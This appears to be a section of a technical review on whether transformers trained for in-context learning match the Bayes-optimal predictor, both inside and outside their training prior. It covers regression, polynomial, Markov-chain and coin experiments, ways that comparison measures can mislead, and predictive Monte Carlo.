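The hypothesis is testable only if it specifies which predictors a given network can express. A good test would use a prior for which plain gradient descent is not the best of those predictors. Suppose there are two weights with prior variances 1 and 0.25, standard Gaussian inputs, ten examples and a noise variance of 0.25. The best linear attention layer would then use a step size of 0.80 for the first weight and 0.59 for the second, while plain gradient descent uses the same step size for both. If shallow networks trained on this prior learned unequal step sizes close to these values, it would support the hypothesis. If they learned equal ones, something other than the pressure to approximate Bayes would have to explain their resemblance to gradient descent.

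## What do models predict on prompts outside the training prior?

A model with a small gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor closely matches it on prompts drawn from the training prior. Test prompts can fall outside that prior in three ways, and the Bayes formula behaves differently in each.

A prompt may come from a task that the prior excludes. For example, the training coins might all have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, while the prompt shows tosses of a coin with bias 0.4. The Bayes-optimal predictor still gives an answer, because both allowed coins give every sequence of tosses a positive probability. As the tosses accumulate, its prediction settles on 0.2, the allowed bias that fits better. It then loses an average of 0.151 bits per toss compared with a predictor that knows the true bias, and a longer prompt doesn't reduce this loss.

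The prior may also allow the task but make it extremely rare. A Gaussian prior excludes no weight vector, but the log density of a standard Gaussian falls by half the squared length. A typical vector in 20 dimensions has a squared length of 20. Tripling its length raises the squared length to 180 and lowers the log density by 80 nats. Although there are many more long vectors than short ones, a random draw has only about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of being this long. The Bayes formula still works well on such tasks if the prompt is long enough. With a single weight of 6, a standard Gaussian prior and a noise variance of 0.25, the Bayes (ridge) estimate averages 4.8 after one example with input 1 and 5.85 after ten such examples.

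Finally, the tasks may come from the prior while the inputs come from a different distribution. This leaves the Bayes formula unchanged, because the probability of the inputs is the same for every task and cancels out:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,p(x_i)}{\int p(w')\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w')\,p(x_i)\,dw'}=\frac{p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)}{\int p(w')\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w')\,dw'}.$$

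The predictor for the training prior therefore remains optimal, and any extra error is the network's own.

Prompts with rare tasks, shifted inputs, or tasks the prior excludes contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so training barely constrains the network's predictions on them. The network might follow the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training prior, a more general algorithm such as least squares, or neither. On long noise-free prompts with rare tasks or shifted inputs, the Bayes-optimal predictor and the more general algorithm make the same predictions. These prompts can show that a network follows neither, but only excluded tasks can clearly show which of the two it follows.

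### Scaling the weights and the inputs

Garg and colleagues ran the best-known tests in 2022 on a network trained on noise-free 20-dimensional linear regression. They multiplied either the regression weights or all the inputs by a constant. With 40 examples, least squares and the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training prior are both exact at every scale. The table shows the network's squared error divided by the dimension. On this measure, always predicting zero gives an error equal to the square of the constant.

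| Factor | Weights scaled | Inputs scaled | Predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 | 9 |

The network handled scaled weights fairly well. Even with tripled weights, its error was 0.3 percent of the error from predicting zero. Probably none of the 32 million weight vectors in training was as long as a typical vector doubled, so the network extrapolated somewhat beyond the lengths it had trained on.

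Scaled inputs caused much larger errors. If Garg and colleagues normalized the errors in the same way here, the network's error on inputs a third of the usual size was almost three times what it would have been had it ignored the prompt. The least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, and multiplying every input and the query by the same constant doesn't change the weights. The network apparently computes its weights by a method that depends on the size of the inputs.

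Garg and colleagues also changed the inputs while keeping their average squared length the same. When the inputs lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace, the errors were 0.036, 0.0014 and 0.00057 with 10, 20 and 40 examples, about as low as on ordinary prompts. This is strong evidence that the model isn't using a crude approximation to least squares, because between 10 and 20 examples the inputs are linearly dependent, which almost never happens with that many examples in training.

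In another test, all the examples had the same pattern of signs, and the query usually had a different one. The errors were 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, compared with 0.02 and 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. With 40 examples, the error was therefore about seven times the usual one, while the exact answer would have had no error. Garg and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as unaffected, and its error was still far below that of nearest-neighbor averaging.

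The network did worse when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, with variances proportional to $1/i^2$. Its error matched that of least squares up to ten examples, then stopped falling. Larger networks were more accurate under shifts of this kind, even when their errors on ordinary prompts were only slightly lower.

A task can also be rare under the prior for reasons other than its size. A transformer trained on random two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units was tested on prompts from linear functions. Two hidden units can represent a linear function exactly, but random weights almost never produce one. The transformer's errors were 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01 with 20, 50 and 100 examples, similar to the 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003 of a two-layer network fitted to each prompt by gradient descent. Least squares needs only 20 examples for an exact answer. The transformer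 therefore behaved more like a method that fits neural networks than one that fits linear functions. Nobody has calculated the Bayes-optimal predictions for this prior, so the evidence is indirect.

### Fixed lists of weight vectors

When the prior is a list of weight vectors, as in the mixtures of 5 or 20 that Pathak and colleagues studied in 2023, scaling or otherwise changing a vector produces a task the prior excludes. They multiplied the vectors by factors from 0.33 to 3, or added a fixed vector of length up to 1 to each. They also scaled the inputs. They then computed the exact posterior mean under the original list on the same kinds of prompts.

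The transformer predicted poorly when the weights were scaled but well when a small vector was added to them, and the posterior mean behaved similarly. On a long prompt, the posterior concentrates on the original vector closest to the new one, so the squared error beyond the noise is the squared distance between the two. Doubling a vector of length √20 gives an error of 20, while adding a vector of length 0.25 gives an error of 0.0625. The network's failure on scaled weights is therefore what the training prior implies, and its success on small additive shifts doesn't show that it can adapt to new tasks.

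Scaling the inputs affected the transformer more than the posterior mean, so this sensitivity was a failure of the network, as in the experiment with Gaussian weights. Pathak and colleagues compared average errors on the shifted prompts rather than individual predictions, so their results support a similar pattern of errors but not an exact match between predictions.

### Training on varied inputs

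Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, explain the sensitivity to inputs for a single linear attention layer. They prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the lowest possible loss from a suitable random starting point. The trained layer tolerates several kinds of shift, but not a change in the distribution of the inputs.

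The reason is that the layer applies the same matrix $\Gamma$ to every prompt. If the training inputs are standard Gaussian and the prompts are long, the best $\Gamma$ is close to the identity. When the test inputs are $c$ times as large, the outputs also grow by a factor of $c$, so the average of the $y_ix_i$, which $\Gamma$ multiplies, becomes about $c^2w$, where $w$ is the true weight vector. Doubling the inputs makes the layer's estimate of the weights four times too large, and shrinking them to a third makes it a ninth of the correct size.

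Zhang and colleagues show that varying the input covariance from prompt to prompt during training does not stop the layer from failing when the covariance changes, even though gradient flow still finds the lowest loss. If half of the training prompts have standard Gaussian inputs and the other half have inputs twice as large, the $\Gamma$ that minimizes the expected squared error on long prompts is about 0.26. With this $\Gamma$, the layer's estimated weights are 105 percent of the true weights for the large inputs but only 26 percent for the standard ones.

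Ridge regression adjusts to the inputs in each prompt, and a deeper network can too. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that larger, nonlinear transformers handled changes in the covariance better, especially after training on varied covariances. So varied training helps only if the architecture can identify the input distribution from the prompt.

### Tasks from the missing part of a sphere

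In the spherical-cap experiment of *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, the prior excludes some tasks. The tasks are weight vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions. The paper trains twelve networks, each with ten layers and a width of 128, on prompts of 50 examples, with cap angles from 15 to 180 degrees.

Networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares on short prompts from their own cap, so they had learned something about the prior, but they failed on tasks far outside it. Networks trained on caps above about 120 degrees had errors similar to those of least squares everywhere on the sphere. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

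The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap never becomes accurate on tasks outside it. On a long prompt with a little noise, it settles on the vector in the cap closest to the true one. If the true vector is directly opposite the center of a 120-degree cap, the closest vector in the cap is 60 degrees away, which gives a squared error of 1 beyond the noise. The trained networks had errors far below this.

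For narrower caps, beating this predictor means little. With a 45-degree cap, its squared error on the opposite task is about 3.4, while predicting zero gives an error of 1. The networks' advantage is meaningful only at larger angles, where their absolute error was also low.

The networks' success outside the prior doesn't contradict the proof that training favors the Bayes-optimal predictor. Without noise, the Bayes-optimal predictor and least squares are both exact on training tasks once the prompt holds ten examples, so they have the same training loss on these prompts. At these lengths, they differ only on prompts that the prior cannot produce. On shorter prompts the Bayes-optimal predictor has lower loss, but only slightly when the cap is wide. A 120-degree cap in ten dimensions leaves out about 6 percent of the sphere, so the Bayes-optimal predictions for it are close to those for the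 whole sphere. The excluded share can't be the full explanation, though, because it shrinks quickly as the dimension grows, while the angle at which the networks start to generalize hardly changes.

Every training weight vector had length 1, but the experiment also included tasks with weight vectors of other lengths. Networks trained on caps of at least about 45 degrees predicted well for vectors shorter than 1 but not for vectors longer than 1.

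### Coefficients outside the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found a much sharper failure. They trained 12-layer networks of width 256 on noise-free polynomials of degree 1 to 6 in one variable, with each coefficient drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They then tested the networks on polynomials with coefficients from wider ranges, keeping the inputs between −1 and 1.

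The network's error on straight lines rose from 0.000009 on the training range to 27 when the coefficients ranged from −10 to 10. Least squares remained exact, and kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel had an error of 0.0023. Naim and colleagues call the increase in the network's error a cliff-shaped collapse and take it as evidence that the transformers don't run a general regression algorithm.

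They did not compare the network with the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training prior, which would also collapse. Unlike a Gaussian prior, the uniform prior excludes every coefficient above 1 or below −1. With a little noise and a long prompt, the posterior settles on the best-fitting line whose coefficients lie within the allowed range. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this amounts to cutting each coefficient off at −1 or 1. For test coefficients between $-s$ and $s$, the expected squared error is then

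$$\frac{4(s-1)^3}{9s}.$$

| Largest coefficient | Transformer | Bayes-optimal for the training prior (from the formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 32.4 |

The network's error is lower at every range beyond the training one, but it grows in much the same way. The collapse is therefore compatible with a network that learned its prior and extrapolates only a little beyond its edge. However, similar average errors don't prove that the individual predictions are similar, and another result from Naim and colleagues fits this reading less well. They divided the outputs in each prompt by their own scale, then multiplied the prediction by that scale. This should bring most tasks back into the training range, but the failure persisted.

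They attribute the collapse to the architecture. Transformers usually normalize the final internal representation before converting it into a prediction. This limits the vector's length and therefore the size of the prediction, while a polynomial can become arbitrarily large. However, a network trained without this final normalization failed in nearly the same way, with errors of 0.025 when the coefficients ranged up to 2 and 36 when they ranged up to 10. We would expect this if the prior caused most of the failure, since both networks had the same prior.

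The architecture better explains failures on larger inputs. A prompt with ordinary examples determines the line, so both Bayes and least squares predict correctly for any query. The transformer's predictions leveled off at fixed values as the query moved away from the training range. First-layer attention also concentrated on fewer examples. Naim and colleagues measure this as one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights, which equals the number of examples if the weights are equal. This measure fell to about 1.8 when queries ranged from −9 to 9. Flattening the attention weights or training with other kinds of attention didn't remove the failure, so the concentration may be a symptom rather than the cause.

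### Permuted labels

Feder and Urbanke's October 2026 tests produced much closer agreement. They trained their networks on Markov chains over 64 tokens, where each token stands for a pair of coordinates that change independently. For each test sequence, they randomly reassigned the 64 labels to the pairs. The relabeled source still has a simple structure, but the coordinates the network learned to read are no longer independent.

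The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training prior can only fit two separate chains. Let $U$ and $V$ be the two coordinates of the current token as the training encoding reads them, and $U'$ and $V'$ those of the next. On a very long sequence, the predictor's regret approaches

$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. The first two terms are the uncertainty that remains if each coordinate is predicted only from its own past. The last term is the uncertainty for a predictor that knows the true source. When $L$, the number that sets how uneven the transition rows are, is 4 for both coordinates, the limit is 2.237 bits. The predictor's loss is then 5.345 bits per token, not far below the 6 bits of a uniform guess, while a predictor that knew the source would lose 3.108.

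After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes-optimal predictor had not quite reached the limit, and its regret was 2.299 bits. The two-layer transformer's regret was 2.309 bits, and the two four-layer networks' regrets were 2.300 and 2.305 bits. For $L=1$, the regret was 1.039 bits for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 1.040 bits for the two-layer network.

The average KL divergence between the two-layer network's predictions and the Bayes-optimal predictor's was below 0.005 bits, so they agreed on individual prompts as well as on average. The network apparently still treated the coordinates as independent. An algorithm that counted transitions between all 64 tokens would eventually learn the relabeled source, but 1,024 tokens give it only about 16 observations per row of its transition table.

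Agreement with the Bayes-optimal predictor was worse on shorter prompts. With $L=1$, the two-layer network's regret after 32 tokens was 0.320 bits above the predictor's, compared with a gap of at most 0.124 bits on ordinary sequences. The four-layer networks had smaller gaps of 0.090 and 0.087 bits with $L=1$.

### Sources that change partway through

In their other test, Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both transition matrices after 256 tokens. A Bayes-optimal predictor whose prior excludes changes recovers slowly, as with the linear systems that changed halfway through a sequence. After 1,024 tokens with $L=4$, the Bayes-optimal predictor's regret was 0.417 bits when both matrices had been replaced and 0.062 bits when neither had. The two-layer transformer's regret was 0.416 and 0.066 bits, respectively.

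The training prior also implies that two changes should add exactly twice as much expected regret as one. The true next-token distribution and the Bayes-optimal prediction are both products of one distribution per coordinate, so the KL divergence between them is the sum of the coordinates' divergences. Each change adds the same expected regret because the coordinates follow the same prior. One change increased the transformer's regret by 0.173 bits, and doubling the unrounded value predicts an increase of 0.345 bits for two. The measured increase was 0.350 bits, and the difference is well within the statistical uncertainty.

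The doubling is a weaker test than the direct comparison with the Bayes-optimal predictor, because its prediction is based on the network's own extra regret for one change. Any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and in the same way would pass. The network's extra regret was also close to the Bayes-optimal predictor's, which was 0.355 bits on these sequences.

### A coin with an excluded bias

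A network trained on coin tosses can depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor when the coin's bias is outside its training prior. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then tested both on a coin with bias 0.4. After 256 tosses, the network trained on the uniform prior had a regret of 0.0028 bits, the same as the Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior. The two-coin network had a regret of 0.130 bits, compared with 0.151 bits for the Bayes-optimal predictor for its prior.

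The two-coin network's predictions were much closer to those of the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training prior than to the correct answer, but they were slightly more accurate than that predictor's. Such prompts never occurred among the network's 1.28 million training sequences. A coin with bias 0.4 gives about 102 ones in 256 tosses, and a coin with bias 0.2 gives that many in fewer than one in a hundred billion sequences.

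The difference was larger when the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The two-coin network's regret was 0.174 bits below the Bayes-optimal predictor's at one point after the switch, and 0.031 bits above it at the end of the sequence. The network with the uniform prior stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayes-optimal predictor in every test.

### Why discrete sources may behave better

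One explanation is that a shifted discrete prompt, such as one with permuted labels, still contains only tokens from the 64 that the network trained on. In regression, by contrast, an input three times the usual size produces an internal representation unlike any in training, and the error can grow without limit.

Something similar seems to hold for the statistics that the network needs. In Feder and Urbanke's account, attention collects the counts and the feed-forward layers turn them into a prediction. With permuted labels or changed matrices, the counts for each coordinate still form an ordinary eight-by-eight table of a kind that the training prior can produce. The network can therefore apply what it learned in training, even though the source as a whole is impossible under the prior. The coin results fit this account well, because training on every bias gave the network sequences with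 every proportion of ones, while the two-coin network was trained only on sequences with proportions near 0.2 and 0.8.

The same account fits much of the regression evidence. Networks trained on wide caps handled weight vectors on the opposite side of the sphere well, and these vectors give outputs of the usual size. Networks did much worse with scaled inputs, large queries and large coefficients, all of which put numbers outside the usual training range into the prompt. On this view, whether the numbers fall within the range seen in training matters more than whether the data are discrete or continuous.

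The experiments also differ in their networks, training budgets and references, so they can't settle the question. A direct test would train two regression networks that differ only in the range of input sizes they were trained on, and test both on the same prompts. This would mirror the two coin networks, which were trained on different ranges of biases.

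## What does agreement with the Bayes-optimal predictor prove?

An error in the reference predictor, a lucky training run or a measure that ignores part of the prediction can each make a network look closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor than it is. Even a real match does not show how the network produces its predictions.

### What a sound comparison needs

For many priors, the reference is a numerical approximation, and a comparison can't separate the approximation's errors from the network's. For example, the sampled posterior mean that Panwar and colleagues used was sometimes less accurate than their networks. Feder and Urbanke also had to use sampling for their shared-base Markov chains. They computed each sampled reference twice, with different random seeds and different numbers of integration points, and accepted an average only if its numerical error was below about 0.003 bits. After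 64 tokens, the largest accepted error was 0.0017 bits, while their eight-layer networks had gaps of up to 0.0066 bits.

Both predictors should run on the same sequences, because some sequences are much harder to predict than others. In one of the shared-base tests ($L=8$, after 256 tokens), the Bayes-optimal regret had a standard error of 0.057 bits over 256 sequences. The network's gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor on those sequences was 0.0008 bits, with a standard error of 0.0018. Had the network run on 256 other sequences, the standard error of the gap would have been about 0.08 bits, far too large to detect gaps of this size.

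These standard errors measure only the variation from the choice of test sequences, so a sound comparison also needs several training runs. Feder and Urbanke trained two four-layer networks on the hidden-encoding source, each on 25.6 million sequences. After 1,024 tokens, one had a gap of 0.069 bits and the other 0.019, with standard errors below 0.001. A single run could therefore have suggested either that four layers are nearly enough or that they are not.

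An average over all prompt lengths can hide where a network fails, since its gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor often peaks at intermediate lengths. Feder and Urbanke also measured how many tokens each predictor needed to reach a given regret. On one product source with a known encoding, the Bayes-optimal predictor reached a regret of 0.1 bits after 725 tokens and the transformer after 862. In six of twelve such comparisons, both needed the same tested length. In the other six, the transformer needed the next tested length, about 19 percent longer.

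A small gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor shows that a network uses some structure only if a good predictor that ignores this structure does clearly worse. On the hidden-encoding source, the counts-plus-one rule ignores the structure and still beat the two-layer networks. Agarwal and colleagues compared against a feed-forward network on hidden Markov models, but an exact filter limited to the last few symbols would have been much harder to beat.

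### How each measure can mislead

The table compares three mistakes about the next toss of a coin. Entropy and KL divergence are in bits.

| Exact probability of a one | Network's probability | Entropy error | Squared distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.0001 | 0.052 |

Coins with bias 0.2 and 0.8 both have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so a network that always confused them would have no entropy error. Squared distance detects this mistake but is the same for the second and third rows, although the third adds about 180 times as much log loss.

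The KL divergence from the Bayes-optimal distribution to the network's equals the network's expected extra log loss compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor. The reverse divergence does not, and it is infinite whenever the network gives any probability to an outcome that the Bayes-optimal predictor rules out.

The loss difference equals the average KL divergence if the test tasks come from the training prior, but it is noisier because it depends on which outcomes were sampled. For Feder and Urbanke's two-coin network, the loss difference over 256 tosses was 0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0013. The average KL divergence was about 0.0000095 bits per toss, or 0.0024 bits over the sequence, with a standard error of 2 percent.

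Away from the training prior, the gap to Bayes can be zero or negative even when the predictions differ. Suppose the true bias is 0.4, and the Bayes-optimal predictor for the two-coin prior has converged to 0.2. In squared loss, a network that predicts 0.4 has a gap of −0.04, and one that predicts 0.6 has a gap of zero, even though 0.6 is twice as far from 0.2 as 0.4 is.

A network can also do better than the Bayes-optimal predictor on one part of the prior by doing worse on another, because Bayes-optimal prediction is best only on average over the whole prior. Feder and Urbanke tested a two-layer network trained on three families of Markov chains. Over four predictions on uniform-base sequences, its loss was 0.027 bits lower than the Bayes-optimal predictor's, with a standard error of 0.009. Its loss was 0.105 bits higher on shared-base sequences and 0.034 bits higher on average over the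 three families.

Implied weights can exaggerate or hide an error when some inputs vary more than others. If one input has a variance of 0.0001, an error of 1 in its weight changes the predictions by only 0.0001 in mean square, so the distance between the weight vectors makes the error look much more serious than it is. Implied weights also describe only the mean of the posterior predictive.

### What Agarwal and colleagues measured

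Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured entropy error. They acknowledge that two different distributions can have the same entropy, but argue that the structure of their tasks allows few such cases. However, many such cases are possible in one of their own tasks, where a hidden one-to-one mapping links 20 inputs to 20 outputs and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After ten pairs, the Bayes-optimal prediction for a new input is uniform over the ten unused outputs, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over the ten outputs already used would have the same entropy but would always be wrong.

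They therefore also report KL divergence and total variation distance for this task and for hidden Markov models, which rules out such a mistake. For new inputs in the mapping task, the KL divergence was 0.00082 nats and the total variation distance was 0.027. They describe the KL divergence as running from the network's distribution to the exact one, but that would be infinite, because a softmax gives some probability to every used output and the exact distribution gives those outputs none. They must have used the other direction or adjusted the probabilities.

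On linear regression with three weights, six examples and noise variance 0.25, the predictions of a four-layer transformer with 857,000 parameters had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact prediction. A Gaussian prediction with the correct variance would have the same divergence if its mean were off by 0.26 standard deviations. The feed-forward network's divergence was 0.22 nats, so the transformer's predictions were clearly better but still not exact.

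### Different posteriors with the same predictions

Even a perfect match between predictions may not show which posterior they come from. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a two-weight regression task whose prompt contains one example, with input (1, 1) and output 1. They compare a Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which puts part of each weight's probability at or near zero and spreads out the rest. Both posteriors have mean (0.5, 0.5), so they give the same mean prediction for every query.

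The difference is easiest to see without noise. Suppose the second prior allows exactly one nonzero weight, equally likely to be either of the two. The posterior then puts half its probability on (1, 0) and half on (0, 1), so the output at the query (1, −1) is either 1 or −1. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the output at this query is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. A network trained on squared loss should predict 0 under either prior.

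A network that outputs a full distribution would reveal the difference here, but for coins even the full distribution can be the same on short prompts. Suppose one prior is uniform and the other gives equal probability to the biases 0.211 and 0.789. Both priors give the same prediction on every prompt of up to two tosses, for example 3/4 after two ones. But after two ones, the posterior probability that the bias exceeds 0.9 is 27 percent under the uniform prior and zero under the other. The predictions first differ after three tosses. After three ones, they are 0.8 under the uniform prior and 0.778 under the other.

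With coins, any two different priors lead to different predictions on some prompt, though that prompt may be long. Experiments leave the prior ambiguous because they use a limited set of prompts or compare only means.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

The remedy that Aswadi and colleagues propose, predictive Monte Carlo, recovers a distribution over tasks from the network's own generated sequences. For a coin, it works as follows:

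1. Give the network a prompt, and draw the next toss at random from its prediction.
2. Add this toss to the prompt and repeat until the sequence is long.
3. Use the share of ones in the completed sequence as one estimate of the bias.
4. Repeat the whole process many times and collect the estimates.

The estimates approximate the network's implicit posterior over the coin's bias for that prompt, or its implicit prior if the prompt was empty. This works because, for an exact Bayesian predictor, generating one toss at a time is equivalent to drawing a bias from the posterior and then repeatedly tossing a coin with that bias, so the share of ones in a long sequence is close to the bias drawn.

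In their coin test, Aswadi and colleagues used a two-layer network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They gave it a prompt with five ones and 27 zeros, generated 450 more tosses, and repeated this 1,000 times. The resulting estimates of the coin's bias closely followed the exact posterior, a beta distribution with mean 6/34, or about 0.176. With an empty prompt, the estimates closely followed the uniform prior.

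For regression, each estimate is a least-squares fit to the completed sequence, and for Markov chains it is a table of transition frequencies. The main experiments used lists of $M$ training tasks and one training run per list. All networks had two layers.

| | Regression | Urns | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 8 weights | 12 ball types | 10 states |
| Parameters | 3.5 million | 118,000 | about 100,000 |
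| Training steps and batch size | 150,000 × 256 | 100,000 × 64 | 100,000 × 128 |
| Training tasks, $M$ | 1 to 65,536 | 1 to 4,096 | 4 to 2,048 |
| Prompt length | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Completed sequence | 64 | 255 | 408 |

The regression noise variance was 0.25. When the list of training tasks was short (eight tasks for regression and urns, four for Markov chains), the recovered prior matched the list, and the recovered posterior on prompts from training tasks matched the memorizing predictor's. As the list grew, the recovered posterior moved toward the generalizing predictor's, which reproduces the task-diversity threshold. With 32 tasks (eight for Markov chains), the recovered posterior also showed transient generalization, approaching the generalizing predictor's during training and then moving to the memorizing predictor's.

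### Where the recovered posterior is hard to interpret

For urns, the threshold appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the predictions on prompts of 16 balls. Aswadi and colleagues explain that the network behaves more like the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. The completed sequences contain 239 generated balls, which the network predicts from longer prompts. So the two methods may disagree only because they test different prompt lengths, and comparing predictions on longer prompts might also have revealed the threshold.

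The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that a transition matrix with 90 free probabilities is hard to recover and that the network is small for the task. They also note that their reference posteriors ignore the information in the first token. Another likely cause is that they add one to every transition count, which biases their estimates but not the reference posteriors. With 400 generated tokens, an average row has about 40 transitions, so a true probability of 0.5 would give an estimate of about 21/50, or 0.42.

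For regression with eight training tasks, the recovered posterior on a prompt from a task outside those eight matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the network may follow neither predictor on such prompts, or that it may not satisfy the conditions that make the procedure valid. They do not know which is correct.

The short generated sequences probably add to the mismatch, because the least-squares fit includes the eight prompt examples as well as the 56 generated ones. An exact memorizing predictor would generate its outputs from a training task, so on a new task the fitted weights would on average lie one eighth of the way from the training task's weights to the new task's. The prompt makes up 6 percent of the completed sequence for urns and 2 percent for Markov chains, and in both cases the recovered posterior resembled the memorizing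 one on new tasks. Running the exact predictors through the same procedure would show how much of the mismatch this explains.

Aswadi and colleagues could not verify the exchangeability condition, which requires the network to give a sequence the same probability whatever the order of its elements. For Markov chains, the equivalent condition is that the probability depends only on the first state and the transition counts. Exact Bayesian predictors for these tasks satisfy these conditions, but a trained network may not. If it doesn't, the sequences it generates could drift instead of settling on one task.

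A weaker condition is that the next prediction must equal the current one on average. For example, under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the predicted probability of a one after three ones and a zero is 2/3. It becomes 5/7 after another one and 4/7 after a zero, and the average, 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, is 2/3. According to Aswadi and colleagues, earlier studies found that large language models and TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, violate this condition. Tests of still weaker conditions on TabPFN have been inconclusive or negative, partly because they take so much computation, but one test on a small network for coin flips gave positive results.

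When the recovered distribution matches a known reference, as it did for prompts from training tasks, the match is good evidence that the procedure worked. Without a match, that evidence is missing, so the procedure is least reliable when it would reveal something new.

### Three claims that need different evidence

One claim is that the network's outputs match the Bayes-optimal predictor's. Supporting it requires a small KL divergence or squared distance at every prompt length and in several runs, on prompts where strong rival predictors give different answers. The claim covers only the kinds of prompts tested. Agarwal and colleagues describe their conclusion as a claim of this kind, about the function from inputs to outputs. As further support, they relabeled the hidden states of their Markov models and found the same entropy error. However, the relabeled models are as likely under the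 training prior as the originals, so any network that is accurate on ordinary prompts should pass this test.

Another claim is that the network holds a posterior. In a behavioral sense, this means its predictions fit together as if they came from one distribution over tasks. Predictive Monte Carlo, together with tests of exchangeability, can support this behavioral claim, but it can't show that the network stores a posterior, because it uses only the network's outputs.

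A transformer can match the Bayes-optimal predictor's predictions without storing a posterior. Under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.5 both after one 1 and one 0 and after ten of each. Another 1 raises it to 0.6 in the first case and to 0.52 in the second. A recurrent network has to keep the difference between the two cases in its memory, but a transformer can attend to the whole prompt again at the next step.

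Showing that a network stores a posterior requires evidence from its activations. Aswadi and colleagues report that *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024) used a linear readout of a transformer's activations to recover the posterior over a Markov model's hidden states. Agarwal and colleagues used readouts to predict only the posterior's entropy, which is weaker evidence because many posteriors have the same entropy. A successful readout doesn't show that the network uses the information.

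The strongest claim is that the computation itself is Bayesian, meaning that the network weighs tasks by how well they explain the prompt and combines their predictions. Feder and Urbanke state that matching losses do not establish this, and suggest comparing the network's attention patterns and activations with the statistics that the Bayes-optimal predictor needs, such as transition counts.

Agarwal and colleagues removed the layers of their mapping network one at a time, and the entropy error rose more than tenfold each time. This shows that every layer matters, but not what each one computes. The task also makes it hard to test whether the network computes explicit probabilities for the possible mappings, because it can give the Bayes-optimal answer without them by spreading probability evenly over the unused outputs.

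As with mixtures of task families, changing the network's internal state would be a more direct test. In a network trained on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, researchers could add log 4 to the encoded log odds favoring the 0.8 coin, which is the change that an additional 1 in the prompt would cause. The predicted probability of a 1 should then rise from 0.5 to 0.68 on an empty prompt, but only from 0.765 to 0.791 after three 1s and a 0. A change that raised the output by a fixed amount would not produce both results.
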